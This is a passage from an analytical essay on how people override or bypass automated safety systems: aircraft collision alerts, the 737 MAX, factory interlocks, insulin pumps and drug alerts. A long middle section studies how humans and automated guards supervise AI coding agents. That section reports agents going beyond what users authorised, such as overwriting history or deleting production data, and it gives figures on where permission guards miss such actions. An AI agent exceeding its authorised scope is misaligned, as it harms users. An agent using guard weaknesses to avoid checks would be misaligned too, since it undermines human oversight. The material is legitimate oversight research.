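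TCAS projects straight-line paths on the assumption that crews comply, and Katz and colleagues consider its poor handling of unexpected behaviour a factor in the Überlingen collision. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) estimated that two flaws in the version then in use, one of which was involved in that collision, would together lead to one collision every three years in European airspace. A later version addressed both flaws.

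### How often pilots comply, and how much it matters

Katz and colleagues cite older modelling which suggests that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold when one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold when both have it and both crews respond. A second equipped aircraft whose crew responds therefore cuts the remaining risk almost 8-fold again.

*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, simulated encounters in which two aircraft would pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, a near-collision, if nobody acted. When both aircraft flew straight and both crews responded to the collision avoidance system, TCAS, it prevented almost all near-collisions. If one crew did not respond, about one in 210 encounters still ended in a near-collision. In harder encounters, where aircraft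 began or stopped climbing or descending shortly beforehand, having one unresponsive crew multiplied the risk by 11.8, or by 8.5 if the aircraft were also turning.

Safety studies usually estimate the risk at a given compliance rate R with a weighted average:

risk = R × (risk if both crews respond) + (1 − R) × (risk if one does not)

Applying the multipliers of 8.5 and 11.8 to different compliance rates gives the following results for the harder encounters.

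| Advisories followed | Risk compared with full compliance |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| 62% | 3.9 to 5.1 times |
| 38% | 5.7 to 7.7 times |

The formula leaves out encounters in which neither crew responds. If each crew independently ignores 10% of advisories, both ignore them in 1% of encounters, and TCAS then has no effect. In simulations with such crews, between 1.0% and 2.1% of encounters ended in a near-collision when crews who ignored the first advisory also ignored later ones, compared with at most 0.4% when everyone responded in the standard way. When crews might still respond to a later advisory, the rate was 0.1% to 0.9%.

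Actual compliance is hard to pin down. In American radar data from 2008 to 2016, covering almost 81,000 encounters near 20 large airports, crews responded to 62% of initial advisories to climb or descend, once parallel approaches were excluded. For Europe, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed 1,176 advisories from a year of radar recordings for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. As *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports, the results depended on how they scored a response:

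| Eight seconds after the advisory | Stricter method | More lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Flown in the opposite direction | 34% | 1% |

The lenient method makes allowances when a pilot has to change vertical speed a lot, for example from a climb to a descent. Much of the 34% may therefore be pilots who were still climbing because they had only just begun to react, rather than pilots who deliberately did the opposite. By 12 seconds the two methods gave nearly the same share followed, at 55% and 54%.

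Pilots report much better compliance than the radar data show. From a survey of 3,800 pilots, researchers estimated that crews fail to follow about 11% of advisories. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* gives 15% from the same survey, but this seems to be the share of pilots (14.7%) who had ever been unable to follow an advisory or had not followed one precisely. Pilots may not count slow or weak responses as failures, which would explain part of the gap.

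The most common reason pilots gave, in 45% of cases, was that they could see the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) argues that a pilot will rationally ignore an alarm that is very likely to be false. In busy European airspace an advisory occurs about once every 7,300 flight hours, while jet airliners worldwide now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, or roughly 90,000 advisories for every collision. The two figures cover different airspace, and TCAS itself prevents some collisions, but a pilot who ignores an advisory will almost always avoid a collision. By the break-even rule for overrides, ignoring advisories could still be a bad policy, because the rare mistake may kill hundreds of people.

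In the European data, an average of 122 flights a day had TCAS out of service, and about 50 aircraft a day were in a mode that gives traffic alerts but no advisories on how to avoid a collision. A compliance rate doesn't count these bypasses.

ACAS Xa, a successor to TCAS, should reduce both the number of alarms and the danger of ignoring them. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* found about 60% fewer advisories overall. The new system improved safety by 16% to 24% when crews complied and by about 47% when one crew did not. Even so, *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* found that unresponsive pilots affect the risk far more than the choice between the two systems.

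### The Boeing 737 MAX

At Three Mile Island and Überlingen, people overrode automation that was responding correctly. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the crews could not override a malfunctioning automatic function for long enough to prevent the crashes.

The function, called MCAS, was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. It relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. When the sensor showed a high angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down. Pilots could counter it with an electric trim switch on the control column, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switch. To stop it completely, the crew had to turn off the electric trim with two cutout switches, and they then had to move the tail by hand with a wheel.

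On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The crew had a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings from the start. The captain countered MCAS, an automated system that was pushing the nose down, more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer. The first officer made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

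The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 knew more than the first crew, because Boeing had reminded airlines of the cutout procedure after the first crash. On 10 March 2019 their sensor failed just after take-off, and they used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. By then the aircraft was out of trim and flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. After about two and a half minutes the electric trim came back on, apparently because the crew hoped to raise the nose with it. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

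What would have happened otherwise is less certain here than at Three Mile Island. A working sensor would have prevented both 737 MAX crashes. Earlier use of the cutout switches would probably have saved the first aircraft, and a lower speed might have saved the second. American and French investigators complained that the Ethiopian report included too little about how the crew had flown. But the American safety board also criticised Boeing's original tests. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS movement, but its tests left out the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

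A right to override helps little if the person has no time to find the fault or cannot physically move the control. The 737 MAX pilots nominally had both an override (the trim switch) and a bypass (the cutout switches). But the override lasted only seconds, and once they used the bypass, they had to trim the aircraft with a wheel they could not turn.

### Defeated interlocks and machine guards

Factory workers bypass protective devices much more routinely. A survey on metalworking machines, published in 2006 by the federation of German accident insurers, estimated that workers bypassed about 37% of the protective devices, temporarily or permanently, and that tampering contributed to about a quarter of accidents at machines. These figures rest largely on the judgement of safety specialists, since people who tape down a switch seldom record it. They are also about 20 years old and may not apply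 to other industries.

Bypassing a safety system can look reasonable to the person doing it. One example comes from the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation of a 2004 explosion at a Formosa Plastics plant in Illinois. An operator went to drain a reactor he had been cleaning. He probably turned the wrong way at the bottom of a staircase and came to an identical reactor that was full and under pressure. An interlock kept its bottom valve shut. He seems to have thought this was a fault, and he opened the valve with an air hose that the plant provided for emergencies. The escaping vapour exploded and killed five workers, including the operator, so the investigators had to infer his reasoning. Formosa's operators had opened valves on the wrong reactors before, without deaths.

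In 2008, two workers died at a Bayer pesticide plant in West Virginia after operators bypassed an interlock that kept chemicals out of a vessel until it was hot enough. The vessel's heater had long had trouble reaching the required temperature, so operators had come to bypass the interlock to start the unit. Many controllers are left in manual for the same reason, because nobody has fixed an underlying fault. Plants usually require a formal permit for each bypass, but at Formosa anyone could reach the air hose used for the bypass.

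### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators see mainly the overrides that went wrong, because an override that prevents an accident may leave nothing to investigate. The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, for example, another crew flew the same 737 MAX with the same faulty sensor. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and landed safely in Jakarta. Their log entry did not mention the cutout switches or the continuous stall warning. Indonesian investigators listed this omission among the factors that contributed to the crash, because it deprived the mechanics and the next crew of important information. Without the crash, few people outside the airline would have heard of the successful override.

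Accident reports also leave out harmless mistakes, so they cannot establish how dangerous a typical override is. In a 2015 review of 90 cases in which aircraft came too close together, EUROCONTROL classed seven as most severe. In two of the seven (29%), a crew had not followed a TCAS advisory, and only luck prevented a collision. But the lenient scoring of the European radar data found that crews ignored or opposed 27% of all advisories to climb or descend, so ignored advisories would be about as common among the worst cases even if ignoring them did no harm. Seven cases are too few to settle this, and some may not have involved an advisory. The simulations are better evidence of the danger because they compare the same encounters with and without a response.

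The German figures on machine guards have a similar gap, because the survey estimated how many devices workers bypassed but not for how many hours. If guards are bypassed for 5% of working hours and a quarter of accidents happen in those hours, the accident rate is about six times as high as when the guards are working. If guards are bypassed for 25% of working hours, the same share of accidents means the rate is no higher.

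Radar monitoring avoids part of the problem because it records advisories whether or not anything went wrong afterwards. But it does not show why the crew responded as they did or what they could see out of the window. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL acknowledged that its compliance study was "not well placed" to tell whether ignoring advisories had made flying less safe.

Hindsight also makes the right choice look easier than it was. An investigator already knows that the valve was stuck or that the other aircraft was descending. The Tupolev crew received a controller's instruction, then a contrary advisory seven seconds later, and had another 36 seconds before the collision. A fairer test is whether other competent people with the same training and instruments would have acted differently. The Three Mile Island crew can be compared with an earlier crew at Davis-Besse, which had also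 turned off the cooling.

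## How people supervise AI agents in experiments and in daily use

Researchers can estimate how often people catch dangerous commands from AI agents. Because a permission prompt is only text on a screen, they can show a person a dangerous command in place of a harmless one, without running it, and record whether the person notices. Accident investigators have less to work with, since they can reconstruct a warning that a crew missed but can't tell how many others the same crew would have caught.

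### The planted commands

Anthropic published a test of this kind in August 2026, as it prepared to make auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the guard's verdicts on the same commands.

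The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The guard blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the guard blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the guard allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
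| Guard allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the guard or the person could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding the person therefore raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point. People caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the guard missed. At their overall rate, they would have caught about 16, and a shortfall this large is unlikely to be chance. The commands that the guard missed seem to have been harder for people too.

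The value of that half-point depends on how rare dangerous commands are. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who reviewed every command would catch one additional dangerous command in about 175,000. At five seconds per command, that is over 240 hours of reading. Preventing the loss of a production database could justify that time, but only if the reviewer stayed as attentive as the average tester.

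That seems unlikely, because testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The guard's rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one planted command, so the decline compares different people at different points rather than following the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

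The setting may also have made people look worse at supervising agents than they are, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and a prompt was mostly an obstacle to finishing a paid task. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted commands were meant to be obvious. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells the product and an agent that stops less often gets more done. Anthropic says that teams using auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. Still, the test setting alone doesn't easily explain the wide gap between the testers and the guard. Even if developers with real stakes caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 54%, far fewer than the guard.

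The study also gives no false override rate for people or for the guard. A guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly fills this gap. It reports that the guard blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions Claude Code took for Anthropic's own staff, so the high catch rate doesn't come from blocking indiscriminately.

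### What the guard misses

The guard does worse when a command is dangerous only because the user didn't agree to it. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and the guard missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. Anthropic found some of the 52 actions because an employee had refused them at the time, so attentive people do catch some such actions.

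An outside test found a much larger weakness. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 operations tasks to three programming agents, each with its own guard. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't state that limit in the request.

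| Agent | Out-of-scope actions the guard approved | Permitted actions the guard blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |

None of the three guards blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. They did little better than the reviewer in the earlier model who overrides at random.

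However, the test was harsh because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the guard had no access to those rules. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence saying which files, jobs or services the agent could touch, the guards missed between 8% and 26% of the same actions and blocked far fewer permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These are best-case results because the sentence came from the answer key.

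A real user would usually know whose files he meant. This is the same kind of private knowledge that made merchants' overrides profitable for new products. But a user can write this knowledge down once, at the start, instead of applying it in every prompt.

### Approval fatigue

When people face too many permission prompts, they stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic gave this problem, known as approval fatigue, as a reason for building the guard, and noted that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. Fatigue might explain the rise, but the agent may also have improved, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

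Some users admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, 107 of whom answered questions about permission prompts. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

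But 77% also said they check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges. If Anthropic's testers had done that, they should have caught far more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The two groups are different people, so the comparison is loose. Still, there was a similar gap among airline pilots, who reported following many more collision warnings than radar showed they had.

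In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, which was not a significant difference. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

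Developers who know about the risks don't seem to review agents' actions more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review. The sample is not representative, since the researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and discarded almost two thirds of the submissions.

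People catch a larger share of an agent's bad actions when they have fewer actions to review and more of them are bad. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of computer commands, had no other work to do, and finished in about 11 minutes.

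The session was too short for fatigue to explain most of the approvals. In this group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight nobody had asked it to check, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Many participants probably thought the call was a good idea. Whether such an approval is an error depends on whether it is judged by what the user asked for or by what the user is happy to accept.

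Yan also tested a filter with a second group. A model approved eight harmless actions by itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants were no stricter than the first group, approving 46% of the seven compared with 40%. Both groups saw the same descriptions of the actions, so a prompt explaining why the model had passed an action on might have worked better.

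Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time. They say that users have to check an agent's steps while pursuing their own goals, and they expect long use to wear away the skills that checking requires, as Bainbridge argued for plant operators. This loss of skill would be slower than the decline in Anthropic's study, since nobody loses the ability to recognise a dangerous command within 50 prompts. Much of their evidence for lost skill comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, rather than from supervising agents.

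### Sessions with the checks turned off

Many users avoid the prompts. Before the change of default, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic. It also found that 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. About half of command-line users had written rules that approve some of these commands in advance. Many of these rules are very broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, allows nearly everything, because the agent can write the program itself.

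Approval rates leave out sessions in which the agent never asks for approval. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when asked, and a quarter of dangerous commands occur in sessions without approval requests, the overall catch rate is about 10%.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. Weak human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had approved actions automatically. Those 80 are 28% of all the reports, which is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start with checks bypassed, so the figure alone can't show that bypassing checks made problems more likely. In 31 reports, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

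Anthropic has also compared the harm done in real sessions under manual approval and in auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners allow Anthropic to analyse their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm rated at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a production database, counted as serious. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

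These percentages cover only flagged sessions, which are not a random sample, so they don't measure the risk of harm in an ordinary session. The ratio between them could also mislead if the safety systems flag more sessions in one mode than in the other. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the seriously harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe.

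Auto-mode sessions may well attract more harmless flags, because they tend to run longer and because an attempt that the guard blocks might trigger a flag without doing any damage. At the payroll company Gusto, the guard blocked something in about 10% of sessions. The users in each group may also differ, since auto mode was optional at the time and some people may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. But longer sessions also give an agent more chances to do harm, so the guard's advantage per action could be larger than it appears from the figures. Randomly assigning the two modes would settle the question.

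### Where users do step in

Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests why. It used a model to work out who made each important decision in about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Permission prompts mostly concern how to do the work, which users have largely left to the agent. Plans also appear less often than permission prompts, are written in ordinary language, and deal with something users already have opinions about. Users may reject a plan just to ask for a change, so the 39% shouldn't be read as the share of plans that were bad.

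Users also interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, looked at how this changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

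Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the data allow other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The automatic-approval figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been different from the start.

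More interruptions don't necessarily mean more protection. The most common reason for interrupting Claude, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next most common, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. None of the common reasons in the study specifically concerns danger. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave similar answers. 65% step in when the agent misunderstands the task, but only 34% do so when it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

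Most of these overrides therefore steer the work, and people who are good at steering may not be good at preventing harm. A user who is watching can redirect a half-finished task, but a deletion may be over before they react. Approval beforehand matters most for irreversible actions, which appeared to make up only 0.8% of a separate sample of nearly a million agent actions by Anthropic's business customers.

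### Taking over from an AI in customer service

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best field experiment on people who supervise an AI agent. It covers 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. In August 2024, Alibaba gave 302 randomly chosen workers an AI agent that handled standard enquiries. These workers supervised the agent, took over when necessary and dealt with all other customers themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without it.

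On the standard enquiries, chats became about 15% shorter, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers were not significantly more likely to come back with the same problem. On the other enquiries, which workers still handled themselves, ratings rose by 0.09 points. Workers with the AI switched away from these chats less often, so some of the benefit of automation went to customers who never dealt with the AI. Standard enquiries were about 6% of the total, and ratings across all chats did not change significantly.

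The AI finished only 35% of its chats alone. In the rest, a worker took over, either by choice or after a monitoring program warned that the AI could not handle the problem or that the customer was getting upset. Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one from the group without AI.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program detected a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
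| Program detected an upset customer | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(The paper measures length on a logarithmic scale and reads the results directly as percentages, so it reports a 64.6% reduction for the last group. The table converts them to ordinary percentages.)

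Workers did well when they took over chats after a technical failure, though those chats ran longer. They did much worse when the program had detected an upset customer. After taking over those chats, they wrote about 9 messages on average, compared with 10 in the others, and did less to find out what was wrong or offer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort when a chat seems beyond saving, and that stepping in earlier would help.

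The second part of this explanation is less certain than it looks, because the experiment randomly assigned workers to groups but did not control which customers became upset. The matched chats had similar topics, customers and workers, but many of those customers would have stayed calm with either a person or an AI. Chats selected because the customer was upset will get poor ratings however well the worker performs. The comparison with workers who stepped in early has the same problem, since those workers may have chosen chats that were easier to save.

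Customers gave low ratings to the chats that nobody took over, but they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. A manager who counted takeovers would class these chats as successes, and judged by repeat contacts, they were. The customers evidently wanted something else too, but neither the monitoring program nor the supervising worker acted on it.

If the four groups of chats would otherwise have been equally long, the extra time spent on chats that people took over offset more than half of the time saved on the rest. But the largest group consisted of problems the AI could not solve, so people were mostly not cancelling a gain they could have had. The trial is also more than two years old, and people would probably need to take over from current agents less often.

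### Why a second judge can make things worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, before AI agents were common. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

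By that rule, adding a person to a guard that catches 89% of dangerous commands should make things worse, but in Anthropic's figures the person helps very slightly. The difference is in who makes the final decision. In most of the older experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then decided, so they could replace a right answer with a wrong one. If a person and a guard can each block a command but neither can approve what the other has blocked, adding a second judge can only increase the number of dangerous commands caught. Any downside is delay or harmless commands blocked by mistake.

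If the guard in the planted-command test referred each of its 937 blocks to a person for a final decision, and people judged them as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the blocked commands and the catch rate would fall from 89% to 13%. Real users would probably take more care over a rare prompt that said the guard had blocked something. But even if they approved only 46%, as participants did when the model in Yan's study passed actions on to them, the catch rate would be about 48%.

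The Alibaba trial fits the older results less well. On standard enquiries, the AI and its supervisor were faster than a worker alone but got lower ratings, so which did better depends on whether speed or satisfaction matters more.

### The industrial pattern in reverse

In several surveys of industrial plants, about 30% of controllers were in manual mode, meaning that operators had taken work away from the automation. Programmers started a quarter of Claude Code sessions with permission checks bypassed, which had the opposite effect of letting the automation do more with less oversight.

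Machine guards are a closer industrial parallel. Metalworkers probably bypass them because they interrupt the job, which is much the same reason that programmers turn off prompts. Users of coding agents therefore treat protective systems as people usually do, but they mostly reverse the usual treatment of systems that do the work. They seldom refuse a command, and their more common mistake is to approve one they should have refused. Even at Alibaba, where people took over most of the AI's chats, workers took over without an alert in only 12% of chats.

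Convenience may explain both habits. Switching a troublesome controller to manual can silence an alarm, and somebody else pays for the wasted energy. Approving an agent's command takes one keystroke, while rejecting it means finding another way to do the task. In both cases, the person choosing the easier option may not notice the harm. A plant with too many controllers in manual loses a little every day, and an engineer can find the loss in the plant's records. But a programmer who approves everything may see only faster work for months before the agent deletes something he needed.

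## How well override rates predict safety

The software that runs an AI agent can record every approval and rejection, so override rates are easy to collect. Finding out whether the person was right is much harder. Insulin pumps, hospital drug alerts and self-driving cars have produced rates of use or override for years, along with some record of the relevant harm, so we can use them to test how well such rates predict harm.

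### Insulin pumps in automatic mode

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. An automated system reads a glucose sensor under the skin and adjusts the pump, although in most systems the user still has to enter meals. In manual mode, the pump delivers insulin at preset rates. Doctors judge the result largely by time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

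People leave these systems on more than many plant operators leave theirs on. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, followed 9,451 users of one system and found that the median user had the automation on for 94.2% of the year. But they included only people who uploaded their data and had used the system for over 12 months, which excludes anyone who gave up on it early. Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, relied on similar uploads from 4,120 users of a Medtronic system. Medtronic employed several of the researchers.

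Children's glucose control generally improves once they start using automation. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* reports that children aged 7 to 13 kept automatic mode on for a median of 80.6% of the time. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over two or three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.5%. In *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, time in range rose from 46.9% to 73.4% over 12 months. However, these children had previously injected insulin, and their time in range had already risen when they used the pump in manual mode. It rose again in the first 28 days of automatic mode, then levelled off. The pump, the accompanying training and the automation probably each account for part of the 26.5-point rise.

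Comparing one user with another is riskier. A family that keeps the system in automatic mode probably also replaces sensors on time and enters meals correctly, which would help the child under any system. None of these studies separates the effect of such care from that of the automation. A rough calculation suggests, though, that utilisation explains little of the difference between people who all use the automation heavily. *Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients* followed 18 patients, and the middle half spent between 92% and 98% of the time in automatic mode. Among the 16 with enough data, time in range averaged 68%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. If automation caused the whole 26.5-point improvement in the children, raising utilisation from 92% to 98% would add 1.6 points of time in range, a tenth of that standard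 deviation. Illness, meals and other drugs probably mattered much more.

Low utilisation isn't always a choice. Children aged 7 to 13 used the sensor 90.9% of the time. Automatic mode needs sensor readings, so they probably had no sensor in use for about half of the time they spent outside it.

In a crossover trial, everyone tries both systems, so differences between users, such as how careful they are, don't bias the comparison. In *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, 36 adults each spent 12 days with automated delivery, which was active for 90.2% of that time, and 12 days with an ordinary pump and sensor. This design can show what people gain from having the automated system, but not how much benefit they lose during an hour of manual mode, because the hours outside automatic mode did not occur at random.

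Studies that follow the same people over time have other problems. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, exits from automatic mode fell from 8.4 a week in the first fortnight to 4.2 in the third month. Time in range improved significantly during the first four weeks but not afterwards. Clinicians had also made the children's mealtime insulin settings more aggressive early on, which could have improved their glucose regardless of the exits. Such systems can also leave automatic mode on their own, for instance when they lose the sensor signal, so a count of exits mixes overrides with technical interruptions.

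### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospital software warns a doctor when a prescription looks dangerous, for example because the patient is allergic to the drug. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that the override rate can exceed 90%. Such a high rate looks alarming because the warnings are meant to protect patients.

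Experts who review doctors' overrides usually judge them appropriate. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, staff overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts in 2016 and 2017. Two pharmacists checked 2,448 of the overrides against set criteria and judged 81.6% of them appropriate. Many of the alerts were mistaken. Some warned against combining two blood thinners when the doctor was replacing one with the other, because the software still listed the old one as active. PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, reports that reviewers judged almost 90% of overrides of maximum-dose alerts appropriate.

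A lower override rate can accompany worse overrides. In primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, staff overrode about 60% of drug interaction alerts. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged only 68.2% of 496 sampled overrides appropriate. The researchers drew the sample from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, which may have made the result look worse. But they had also screened out many unimportant alerts, so fewer of the remaining ones warranted an override.

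In a more extreme example from the intensive care data, staff overrode just 2.3% of alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients, and the pharmacists judged 86% of the overrides they reviewed inappropriate. Override precision was therefore lowest for these alerts. But if the reviewed overrides were typical, only about 2% of these alerts ended in a mistaken override, compared with roughly 16% of alerts of all types. Judging how well staff handle alerts requires both the override rate and override precision.

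Harm seems to depend on whether the override was appropriate. The Boston researchers found 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes an earlier study of more than 47,000 overrides. That study identified only seven drug injuries, but it also found that they were more likely after mistaken overrides.

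The sixfold difference in Boston may be partly an artefact. Most of the interaction alerts concerned drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the pharmacists took the patient's earlier heart tracing into account when judging an override. The researchers counted a sufficiently abnormal later tracing as a drug injury. If a patient's tracing was abnormal from the start, the pharmacists could judge the override inappropriate and the researchers could count an injury, even if the drug did nothing. The researchers considered only four of the 56 injuries they describe to be definite.

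These studies examined only the alerts that doctors overrode. A doctor who obeys a mistaken alert may withhold a drug the patient needs, and override counts don't include those cases. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes a better design, which randomly sampled both overridden and obeyed alerts. The researchers also found that many doctors obeyed an alert and then prescribed the same drug again. They counted these cases as overrides if the patient got an identical prescription within 48 hours, whereas a log that records only the first click would count them as acceptances.

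### Self-driving cars and disengagements

From 2014 until 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report "disengagements". A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies also reported miles driven, so anyone could calculate each company's disengagement rate.

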